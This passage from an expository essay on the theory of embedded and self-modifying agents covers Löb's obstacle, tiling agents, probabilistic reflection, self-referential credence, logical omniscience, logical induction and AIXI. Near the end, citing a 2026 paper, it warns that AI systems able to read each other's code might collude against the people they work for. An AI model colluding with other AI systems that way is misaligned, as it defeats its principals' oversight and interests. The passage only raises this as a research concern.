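The second step is the claim that □P → P for every sentence P of the form "action a is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a given action only if T proves that the action is safe. If T proved the implication for every action, T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. For the same reason, it cannot give a general argument for trusting its own future decisions, even if it never changes its program.

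An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ with an added axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can build one that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀. The series ends there, after three successors. Each has weaker mathematics than its builder, although one would hope for successors that reason better.

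If an engineer permitted the agent to build copies of itself, the permission would give the agent no reason to think that copying is safe, and it would not help with a successor of a different design.

One danger of trust without a reason is what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but can choose the day. If it trusts its future self to press the button, it can leave the job until tomorrow. If it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button. Each day's decision seems reasonable given that trust, and the agent never runs into a contradiction that would show the trust is misplaced.

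Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work led to a repair called parametric polymorphism. Roughly, the agent proves that things will go well for κ more steps, where κ is an unspecified whole number. It treats a successor's proof about κ steps as good evidence for only κ − 1 steps. Its trust still drops by one with each generation, but all generations can use the same system because κ is not any particular number. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that these agents never discover anything about κ, including that it has run out, so each can always build another. The results cover only satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and meliorizers, which accept any improvement on a fallback plan. Neither kind of agent looks for the best plan.

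### Trust without proof

The obstacle would matter less if it affected only agents that insist on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance, and ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility has such trust.

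Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because any plan that includes self-modification has the same payoff as a plan to take the same actions without it. But this agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust another decision.

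Another version chooses separately in each situation and may be unsure what it will do in the others. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine that such an agent must press a green or a red button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, green has an expected value of 10q dollars and red has 5(1 − q). It therefore prefers red when q is below one third, and may end up with $5. An agent like this would have good reason to modify itself.

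The most interesting theorem in the paper assumes that such failures do not occur. It does not require the agent to know what it will do later, only that its later choices will maximize expected utility. People rely on this kind of trust when they plan a drive to a new city without planning every turn.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are still strong. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also value "whichever action turns out best" at least as highly as the action that actually is best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Our player in the tournament does not know this. The proof also relies on expectations about expectations, so the agent needs credences about its own credences, which lead to paradoxes too.

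### Credences about one's own credences

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences, because it would then contain a liar sentence. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can come much closer to defining its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

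Let P(φ) be the agent's actual credence in a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for this credence in the agent's own language. One would like the agent to know its credences exactly, so that if P(φ) = 0.7, it is certain that P('φ') = 0.7. The following sentence, G, makes this impossible:

*The agent's credence in G is below 0.3.*

If the agent's credence in G is below 0.3, the agent knows this and is therefore certain of G, so its credence must be 1. If its credence is 0.3 or more, the agent knows that too and is certain that G is false, so its credence must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no credence in G is consistent with perfect self-knowledge.

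Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The agent then knows its own credence to any number of decimal places but may not know it exactly. This is enough to give G a credence. The table below shows what each possible credence would lead to, and therefore which one G gets.

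| Actual credence in G | What the agent is certain of | Credence in G this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Its credence is below 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Its credence is above 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Its credence is within any margin of 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Only 0.3 is among the values it allows, so it is a fixed point. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement of the result, explains that the agent is certain its credence is between 0.2999 and 0.30001. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the credence is slightly below 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance that it is not.

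The lamp box had no correct forecast because its response jumped from one value to another. Here the response also jumps, from 1 to 0 as the credence passes 0.3, but at 0.3 the agent's slight uncertainty about itself allows every value in between. The general proof applies this idea to all sentences at once by pairing each possible assignment of credences with the set of assignments that give credence 1 to all the approximate facts about the original. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of any two of its members. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which extends Brouwer's to functions that return sets, then guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

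### What probabilistic reflection leaves out

The proof shows that suitable credences exist but gives no method for computing them. Logical induction later provided a computable method with a related kind of self-trust.

The agent is also certain of something false about its own credence. Let H be the sentence "The agent's credence in H is below 1." If the credence were below 1, the agent would know this and so be certain of H, so its credence must be exactly 1. The reflection principle then makes it certain that its credence in H is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. But being certain of H, it is also certain that this credence is below 1. It therefore believes that its credence falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than any ordinary fraction, when its credence is in fact 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any credences that satisfy the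 principle give probability zero to the ordinary whole numbers being the only ones. The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that an agent certain of each statement in an infinite list is certain of all of them together. Without this rule, a version of the principle is compatible with ordinary arithmetic. For most practical purposes the error is too small to matter, like the rounding errors that lead programmers to avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

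More troubling, the agent cannot be certain of the reflection principle itself. If it were, it could reason that its credence in H is below 1, and so below some number b that is also less than 1. The principle would then make it certain that its credence is below b, and so certain of H, which means that its credence is 1 after all. The second principle of the Knower therefore fails again, because the agent can satisfy the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does, just as a sound system cannot prove that it is sound.

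*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* was written in the hope of overcoming the Löbian obstacle, but its announcement acknowledges that it did not yet show how an agent could use the result to modify itself. In a comment on the paper, a reader showed that the five-and-ten problem can also return. The agent chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence states that the agent's credence in it is below 0.1, so the agent gives it a credence of 0.1 and the gamble is worth $9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the reflection principle places hardly any limits on its credences *given* that it gambles. On that condition, it may give the sentence a credence of 0.6, which makes the gamble look worth only $4. The agent therefore takes the $5, as it expected.

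### Can it be rational to have incoherent credences?

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that sentences of this kind can make it irrational to obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ada knows her own credences exactly, and consider the sentence A:

*Ada's credence in A is below ½.*

A common defence of the probability laws appeals to accuracy. Each credence is scored by the square of its distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Normally, for any set of credences that breaks the laws, there is a lawful set that scores better whatever the facts are. But Ada's credence in A helps determine what the facts are.

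| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Is A true? | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

If her two credences must add up to 1, the best score she can get is 0.50. She does better with the last pair, which adds up to 1.5. Caie concludes that if accuracy is what matters, Ada should have these incoherent credences.

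Betting also seems to count against coherence, because anyone who knows Ada's credence in A can win money from her. If her credence is ½ or more, A is false, and she loses whatever she pays for a ticket on it. If her credence is lower, A is true, and she loses by selling a ticket at the price she thinks fair.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, answers that Ada should judge possible credences using her current ones. Suppose her current credence in A is ½, and she treats the truth of A as an open question. The pair ½ and ½ then has an expected score of 0.50. The pair ½ and 1 scores 1.25 if A is true and 0.25 if it is false, for an expected score of 0.75, so it looks worse. Campbell-Moore also suggests that Ada should not use her credences as betting prices here.

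The disagreement is partly about whether a credence is an estimate of the truth or something one may choose for its effects. Ada scores well on Caie's test by having a credence that makes A false, even though she is then certain that A is false while still giving it a credence of ½. That seems a poor way to form beliefs, so Campbell-Moore's test is better for estimates. But it works only if Ada does not know her exact credence, because if she knew it was ½, she would know that A is false. The reflection principle allows for this uncertainty, since an agent that follows it gives A a credence of ½ but is unsure whether its credence is slightly below that.

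Perhaps Ada should not have a precise credence in A. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that she should suspend judgment, and *How to express self-referential probability* gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. With either approach, Ada would not have to choose a number that her own choice undermines. But if the range for A is 0 to 1, the expected value of a ticket that pays $10 if A is true could be anything from $0 to $10, and she would need a rule other than maximizing expected utility to decide whether to buy it.

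## What is lost by assuming that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs?

Most mathematical questions are not about an agent's own credences, so no paradox prevents the agent from having a credence in the answer. But the standard models of knowledge and probability require the agent to be certain of the correct answer. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this as a problem in 1950, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed fixes since then.

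### How the assumption enters the models

Suppose a friend multiplies two primes of 300 digits each, p and q, and tells Ada the product, N. In a possible-worlds model, Ada's information in world u leaves open a set of worlds, K(u), and she knows an event if it contains all of them. Let E be the event that her friend multiplied two primes and got N, and let F be the event that the primes were p and q. Since N has only one factorization into primes, every world in E is also in F. So

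K(u) ⊆ E and E ⊆ F, therefore K(u) ⊆ F

and Ada knows the two primes. Wolpert, who uses this example, calls the result absurd. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but some of the encryption used online relies on nobody being able to reverse the calculation. The model cannot represent the difference. F also lies within E, so E and F are one event under two descriptions.

The probability laws have the same effect, because they require a credence of 1 or 0 in any claim that logic settles, such as the claim that the chess player's sacrifice wins. Another example, from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ada must be as sure of this claim, if it is true, or of its negation, if it is false, as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

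The betting argument for the probability laws has the same flaw. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. For example, Ada pays $10 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the digit is a 7. If the bookmaker has looked up the digit and found a 3, she is certain to lose. We don't usually call people irrational for losing a bet to someone with better information.

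### What is a calculation worth?

Assuming logical omniscience also removes any reason to check a calculation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) compares a sure payment with a bet on a binary digit of π too distant for anyone to calculate. Suppose instead that a computer can find the digit in an hour. Ada may take $60, or a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. She has no idea what the digit is, so the ticket is worth $50 to her and she should take the $60.

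Now a company offers to calculate the digit before she chooses.

| Result | Ada's credence in this result | Best choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | Ticket | $100 |
| 0 | ½ | Sure payment | $60 |

With the calculation she can expect $80 on average, $20 more than without it, so she should be willing to pay up to $20 for it. In general, the value of a calculation is the average of the best expected utility after each possible result, minus the best expected utility now.

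The standard model requires Ada to be certain of the digit already. If it is 1, she takes the ticket and gets $100 whether or not she does the calculation. If it is 0, she takes the $60 either way. The calculation is therefore worth nothing to her in either case (100 − 100 or 60 − 60). By the same reasoning, nobody should pay an accountant to add up figures they already have.

Once we allow a credence of ½, we can also calculate how much an unreliable check is worth. Suppose a quick program gets the digit right 90 per cent of the time. If it prints 1, the ticket is worth $90, and if it prints 0, Ada takes the $60. The average is $75, so running the program is worth $15. A program that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her, because the ticket is worth no more than $60 even when the program prints 1.

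Good allowed for such decisions in 1971. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, he distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes, and discussed chess programs as an application. But working out the value of checking something also takes thought. Someone with a minute left on her chess clock cannot spend it calculating how best to use it, so type II rationality must rely on rules of thumb at some point.

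### A reasonable belief that was false

Mathematicians often have good evidence for claims they cannot prove, and occasionally the claims are false. A recent example of an unproved claim is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999. It concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, which is about a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The hypothesis is that even the best methods need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

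Researchers had good reasons to believe the hypothesis. They had spent decades looking for faster methods, and each improvement slowed the exponential growth without ending it. They also used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, *Computational Complexity*).

The hypothesis that mathematicians can now disprove was already false in 1999, so the probability laws required a credence of 0 in it then too. By that standard, an expert who knew the history and was 90 per cent sure of the hypothesis did worse than someone who had dismissed it on a whim. The failed attempts were a large part of the evidence anyone had, but a logically omniscient agent would have learned nothing from them because it would have known in advance how each would turn out.

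### Would unlimited time be enough?

A computer program cannot become logically omniscient just by having enough time. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any system that assigns probabilities to scientific hypotheses. Its language should be rich enough for science, and so include arithmetic, and people should be able to find out the probabilities, ideally by computing them. These demands conflict if every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, because then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, let alone a program compute them. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible.

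Mercier and his co-authors then relax the requirement so that it depends on what is provable. Arithmetic can define some probabilities of this kind, but no program can compute them. A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, probabilities that are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theorems contradict. Let it print "yes" if the result is above ½ and "no" otherwise. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D:

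*The program prints "no" when given D.*

If the program prints "no", a record of its run proves D, so D is a theorem and the program should have printed "yes". If it prints "yes", the record disproves D, so it should have printed "no". So no program can give a final and correct set of probabilities, but this doesn't rule out a program that revises its probabilities forever and gets closer.

### Worlds where arithmetic fails

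The most direct way to model Ada as not knowing the factors of N is to add worlds in which N has different factors. Jaakko Hintikka defended such "impossible worlds" in 1975. If Ada's information doesn't rule out all of these worlds, E no longer lies within F. She can also believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis by considering only worlds where it holds.

If every list of sentences counts as a world, logic no longer limits what Ada believes. She can know "it is raining and cold" without knowing that it is raining. Requiring each world to include whatever follows in one step from what it already includes would rule out such obvious mistakes, but it would also bring back every consequence, because the steps can be repeated. Hintikka used worlds in which an inconsistency appears only to someone who examines enough objects. Ada then knows whatever follows within a certain depth of analysis and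 may miss the rest, but the theory does not determine the depth.

In 1987, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the ordinary worlds and added a list of sentences the agent is aware of. Ada explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every world her information leaves open *and* it is on her list. If "N = p × q" is not on the list, she does not explicitly know it. This approach gives up very little logic, but the list alone determines which consequences of her information she explicitly knows, so a useful theory has to explain what belongs on it. One option is to include only the sentences whose truth she can establish within some time limit.

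However, awareness cannot explain mathematical mistakes, because the list can only remove beliefs from those a logically omniscient agent would have. Since the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false in every ordinary world, the model can represent experts who had no opinion about it but not experts who believed it.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) develops the related idea that an agent is ignorant about any claim whose topic it does not grasp. The paper adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could have known that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear weapons. He was therefore ignorant about the claim that England could avoid a war with France and either could or could not avoid a nuclear one, even though this is logically equivalent to the claim he could have known. This is a convincing account of missing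 concepts, but it does not explain why Ada cannot name the factors. She grasps multiplication and each of the numbers but has not done the calculation.

Wolpert instead ties knowledge to the ability to answer questions correctly. By this standard, a rock on the moon does not know whether it is in sunlight, though a possible-worlds model can count it as knowing because its temperature depends on whether it is. In his theory, an agent can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B. This avoids logical omniscience, but the theory doesn't guarantee that an agent will make even easy inferences.

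### Weaker rules for credences

Ada needs credences to work out how much to pay for a calculation, and models of knowledge don't provide them. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's credences need only be consistent with the logical facts that the person knows. Ada doesn't have to be at least as confident of B as of A until she has proved that A implies B. She may therefore give the digit of π a credence of ½, and an expert in 1999 could believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis without breaking any rule. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what Ada's credences should be before she has found a proof. For example, someone can be 99 per cent sure of each of two incompatible claims without breaking any rule, as long as she hasn't noticed the conflict.

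Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal concerns how logical discoveries support scientific theories. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if H is the theory and E is evidence that already has a credence of 1, Bayes' theorem gives

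P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

so the old evidence gives the theory no support.

Garber answers that Einstein discovered a logical fact, L, that H implies E. Garber treats L as a basic sentence about which a physicist may be unsure. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 in H and 0.5 in L, and is sure that H implies *some* definite shift. If L is false, H implies the wrong shift, so H is false too. All of her credence in H is therefore in cases where L is true, and learning L doubles that credence from 0.3 to P(H | L) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

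Garber's proposal keeps the usual rule for learning from evidence, but the physicist must still be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Recognizing all of these is about as hard as solving 3-SAT, so the proposal still makes an unrealistic demand.

Gaifman suggested in 2004 that an agent's credences should obey the probability laws only within a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to the deductions it can carry out. Ada could then have coherent credences in ten claims about N without having any in the thousands of other claims that bear on them. But she would no longer have a single set of credences for every purpose, because her credences belong to a particular context and may have to change when she considers a new sentence.

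### Should the ideal be kept?

Declan Smithies defended this standard in 2015, arguing that rationality requires certainty of all logical truths and that people fall short of it because of their limited abilities. In his view, the logical facts themselves justify this certainty, even for someone who could never work them out. In 2018, Sinan Dogramaci argued that the probability laws become empty if we weaken them to fit whatever a person regards as possible. Dogramaci instead proposed rules for the process of reasoning that suit reasoners with limited computing resources.

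Smithies's view explains why a proof settles a question for everyone. Applied to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it implies that the experts of 1999 already had a justification for rejecting the hypothesis that nobody could use. But they also had to decide whether to spend years looking for a fast method, and the advice to be certain of the correct answer didn't help them decide. Someone who accepts the ideal still needs another standard for such decisions, whether or not coming closer to the ideal is an improvement.

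### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a standard that a computer program can meet. A *logical inductor* assigns credences to the sentences of a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow theorem prover outputs what it has proved so far. The credence on day n in a sentence φ, written Pₙ(φ), works like a price at which anyone may buy or sell a ticket that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

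The traders are programs that look for mispriced tickets. A trader must compute its orders for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny price change cannot make a trader jump from buying to selling.

Many tickets are on sentences that the prover has not settled. We value them by considering every assignment of true and false to the sentences that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems reported so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses, across all these assignments and all days, stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

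If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one ticket a day. The trader would risk some money until the prover reported the theorem, then gain 50 cents every day without end. This cannot happen in a market that meets the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a ticket on φ costs 20 cents and one on ψ costs 30 cents, and the prover proves "φ or ψ" but never settles either one. Buying ten tickets on each costs $5. At least ten of the twenty will pay $1 each, so the trader gains at least $5. If it could repeat this forever, it would exploit the market, so prices must eventually be consistent with each other even for sentences that nobody can prove or disprove.

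The criterion weakens the usual ban on Dutch books in two ways. It applies only to bookmakers who calculate quickly, and it rules out only unlimited gains from a limited risk. Ada can therefore lose an occasional bet to someone who has looked up a digit of π.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to choose prices that allow for the traders' orders, but those orders depend on the prices. It solves this with a fixed point, as the pollster did. For a single trader, consider a rule that raises each price by the number of tickets the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged.

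Suppose a trader orders 0.7 − p tickets on φ when the price is p, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.5 it buys 0.2 tickets, so the adjusted price is 0.7. At 0.7 it orders nothing, so 0.7 is the fixed point. A trader that always buys one ticket pushes the price up to $1, the most a ticket can be worth. At a fixed point, a trader either orders nothing, buys for $1 or sells for $0, so it cannot gain in any possible world.

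The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1, the trader can never gain more than $1 in total.

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the algorithm combines them into one large trading firm:

1. It lists all the traders and lets the kth one start on day k, so only finitely many are active at any time.
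2. It runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. It shrinks all the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by a factor of 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. All the copies together can then lose at most $2.
4. It sets the prices so that the firm as a whole can never gain more than $1.

If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would bring the firm unlimited gains, and the other copies' losses of at most $2 could not cancel them. But the firm cannot gain more than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

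### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a credence of 1. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience about what is provable but never reaches it.

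A logical inductor can learn to predict theorems long before they are proved. Imagine a program that prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes longer and longer to run. Running it on input n would prove that it prints one of the three, although this might take centuries. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and assigns the nth claim a probability near 1 by day n, long before the proof arrives. It does the same for any series of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

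When a logical inductor can find no pattern, it uses frequencies. For example, it learns to assign about 10 per cent credence to the claim that a distant decimal digit of π is a 7, provided no quick method predicts such digits better. Ada needed a credence like this to work out what the calculation was worth.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a credence of 80 per cent are true. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this. When a logical inductor works through a series of sentences that the prover will eventually decide, it gives some of them a credence of about 80 per cent when it reaches them. The proportion of these that are true converges to about 80 per cent, if it converges at all. More generally, no quick method of selecting sentences can reveal credences that are persistently too high or persistently too low.

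The condition that the proportion settles down is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on the parity of a single unpredictable digit. A credence of ½ in each sentence is reasonable, but it looks much too low after a huge block of truths and much too high after an even bigger block of falsehoods. The theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If the logical inductor can learn the outcome of each prediction before it makes the next, the average error does go to zero.

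### Trusting one's later prices

A logical inductor also learns its own prices. Suppose that, for each day n, a sentence states "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". The inductor's day-n price for that sentence approaches 0.8 as n grows. As with the reflection principle, the price gets so close to 0.8 that the inductor cannot tell which side it is on. This is possible because the traders' orders change continuously with the price. If traders could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every price from 0.8 up, no price would balance the market.

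A logical inductor's current credence in a sentence comes to match the credence it expects to have later, so it never expects to change its mind in a particular direction. It also has a stronger property called self-trust. Roughly, its credence in φ, conditional on its later giving φ a credence above 0.95, is at least 0.95, even if it now thinks φ unlikely. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proof from having comparable trust in its own proofs.

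The theorem replaces the sharp threshold implied by "above" with a gradual one, because a sharp threshold would fail for some self-referential sentences. Let φ be the sentence "my later price for φ will be below ½". On the assumption that the later price will be ½ or more, φ is false, so the logical inductor should now give φ almost no credence, despite that later price.

A logical inductor's trust in its theorem prover is also limited. A logical inductor for arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of up to n symbols, or 2ⁿ, or any other computable length. But its credence that arithmetic is entirely free of contradictions stays below 1 forever, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

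### Why nobody could use it

The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one set of fractions after another, for a growing mixture of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A cleverer program might run faster, but there would still be no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices.

To see why, suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ, and succeeds if φ is a theorem. The second looks for a margin, and a day after the corresponding deadline, at which the price of φ is still too low. It succeeds if φ is not a theorem, because the final price of φ is then below 1. But no program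 can decide in every case whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

The criterion also doesn't restrict a logical inductor's prices over any finite number of days. The prices could be nonsense for the first billion days and the inductor would still meet the criterion. We therefore can't use the criterion to determine what credence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis was reasonable in 1999. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no usable estimates of how much computation such a reasoner will need for a given task.

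Finally, a logical inductor does not choose what to think about. It can supply the credence of ½ that makes calculating a digit worth $20, but it cannot respond to the money at stake by concentrating on that digit.

### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea directly to choices. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a predicted reward for choosing it.

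A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of actual rewards below predicted rewards in these tests grows without limit.

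Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a payment equal to a new, unpredictable binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. The digit pays more than that on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of x and ½ on average. It must therefore take the digit when x is below ½ and the sure payment when x is above ½, with increasingly rare exceptions.

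The same reasoning shows why a calculation can be worth paying for. Suppose Ada faces her choice every day with a new digit, and can pay $10 to have the digit calculated first. Paying earns her $80 − $10 = $70 on average. A hypothesis that recommends paying and promises slightly less than $70 will pass its tests, so she must learn to earn about $70 a day, which is more than she would get from the sure $60 or from betting without the calculation.

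The theory also covers a choice on which a logically omniscient agent contradicts itself. One option gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would pick the first option, it would know that the second gives 1 and pick that instead. If it knew it would pick the second, it would know that the second gives 0 and pick the first. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction by learning from its rewards. Whenever it tests the second option it gets 0, while the hypothesis that the first option gives ½ always proves correct. It therefore learns to take the first option nearly every time.

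Like logical induction, this theory describes the long run. The agent may bet badly on π at first, and Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on an open conjecture. The agent also considers only the reward for its present decision, and it learns by acting on promises that may be false. This is harmless when the agent loses at most one unit of reward from a false promise, but an agent that had to test a promise about an irreversible action might not be able to learn from the result.

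When two such agents play against each other, they can settle into many patterns. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate even though neither takes future rounds into account, but they may also learn to defect. The theory requires only that each agent gets at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) considers using logical induction when programs can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate won't cooperate if time runs out first, however likely the opponent's cooperation seems. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it while the search for a proof continues. The same paper warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might use this ability to collude against the people they work for, and notes that researchers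 have explored very little of this area.

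## Can an unlimited learner count itself among the things it learns about?

Unlike a logical inductor, which only assigns credences to mathematical sentences, AIXI also acts. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. But no program could simulate AIXI itself, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the hypotheses, and they lack a grain of truth in that world.

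### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history so far and the latest action. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all those in its class:

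ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e | a), where w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here e is a series of percepts, a is the series of actions AIXI took, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 12 bits long gets 1/4,096. The weights follow Ray Solomonoff's idea of feeding a universal computer coin flips in place of a program, in which case any particular 10-bit program has a 1/1,024 chance of coming up. Simpler environments start with more weight, but every environment in the class has some.

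Suppose that only two environments are left, and that each has a red and a green lever. In the 10-bit environment the red lever always pays 1 and the green one pays 0, and in the 12-bit environment it is the other way round. AIXI's credences in them are then 0.8 and 0.2. With two cycles to go, it compares the total rewards it can expect:

- Red first: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8
- Green first: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

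One pull is enough to show which environment AIXI is in, so it is sure of the second reward either way. It pulls the red lever. In general, with two cycles left, AIXI picks the action a₁ that maximizes

Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the percepts e₁ and e₂. The maximum over a₂ comes after the sum over e₁ because AIXI will have seen e₁ by the time it chooses a₂. For more cycles, the formula goes on alternating sums and maxima.

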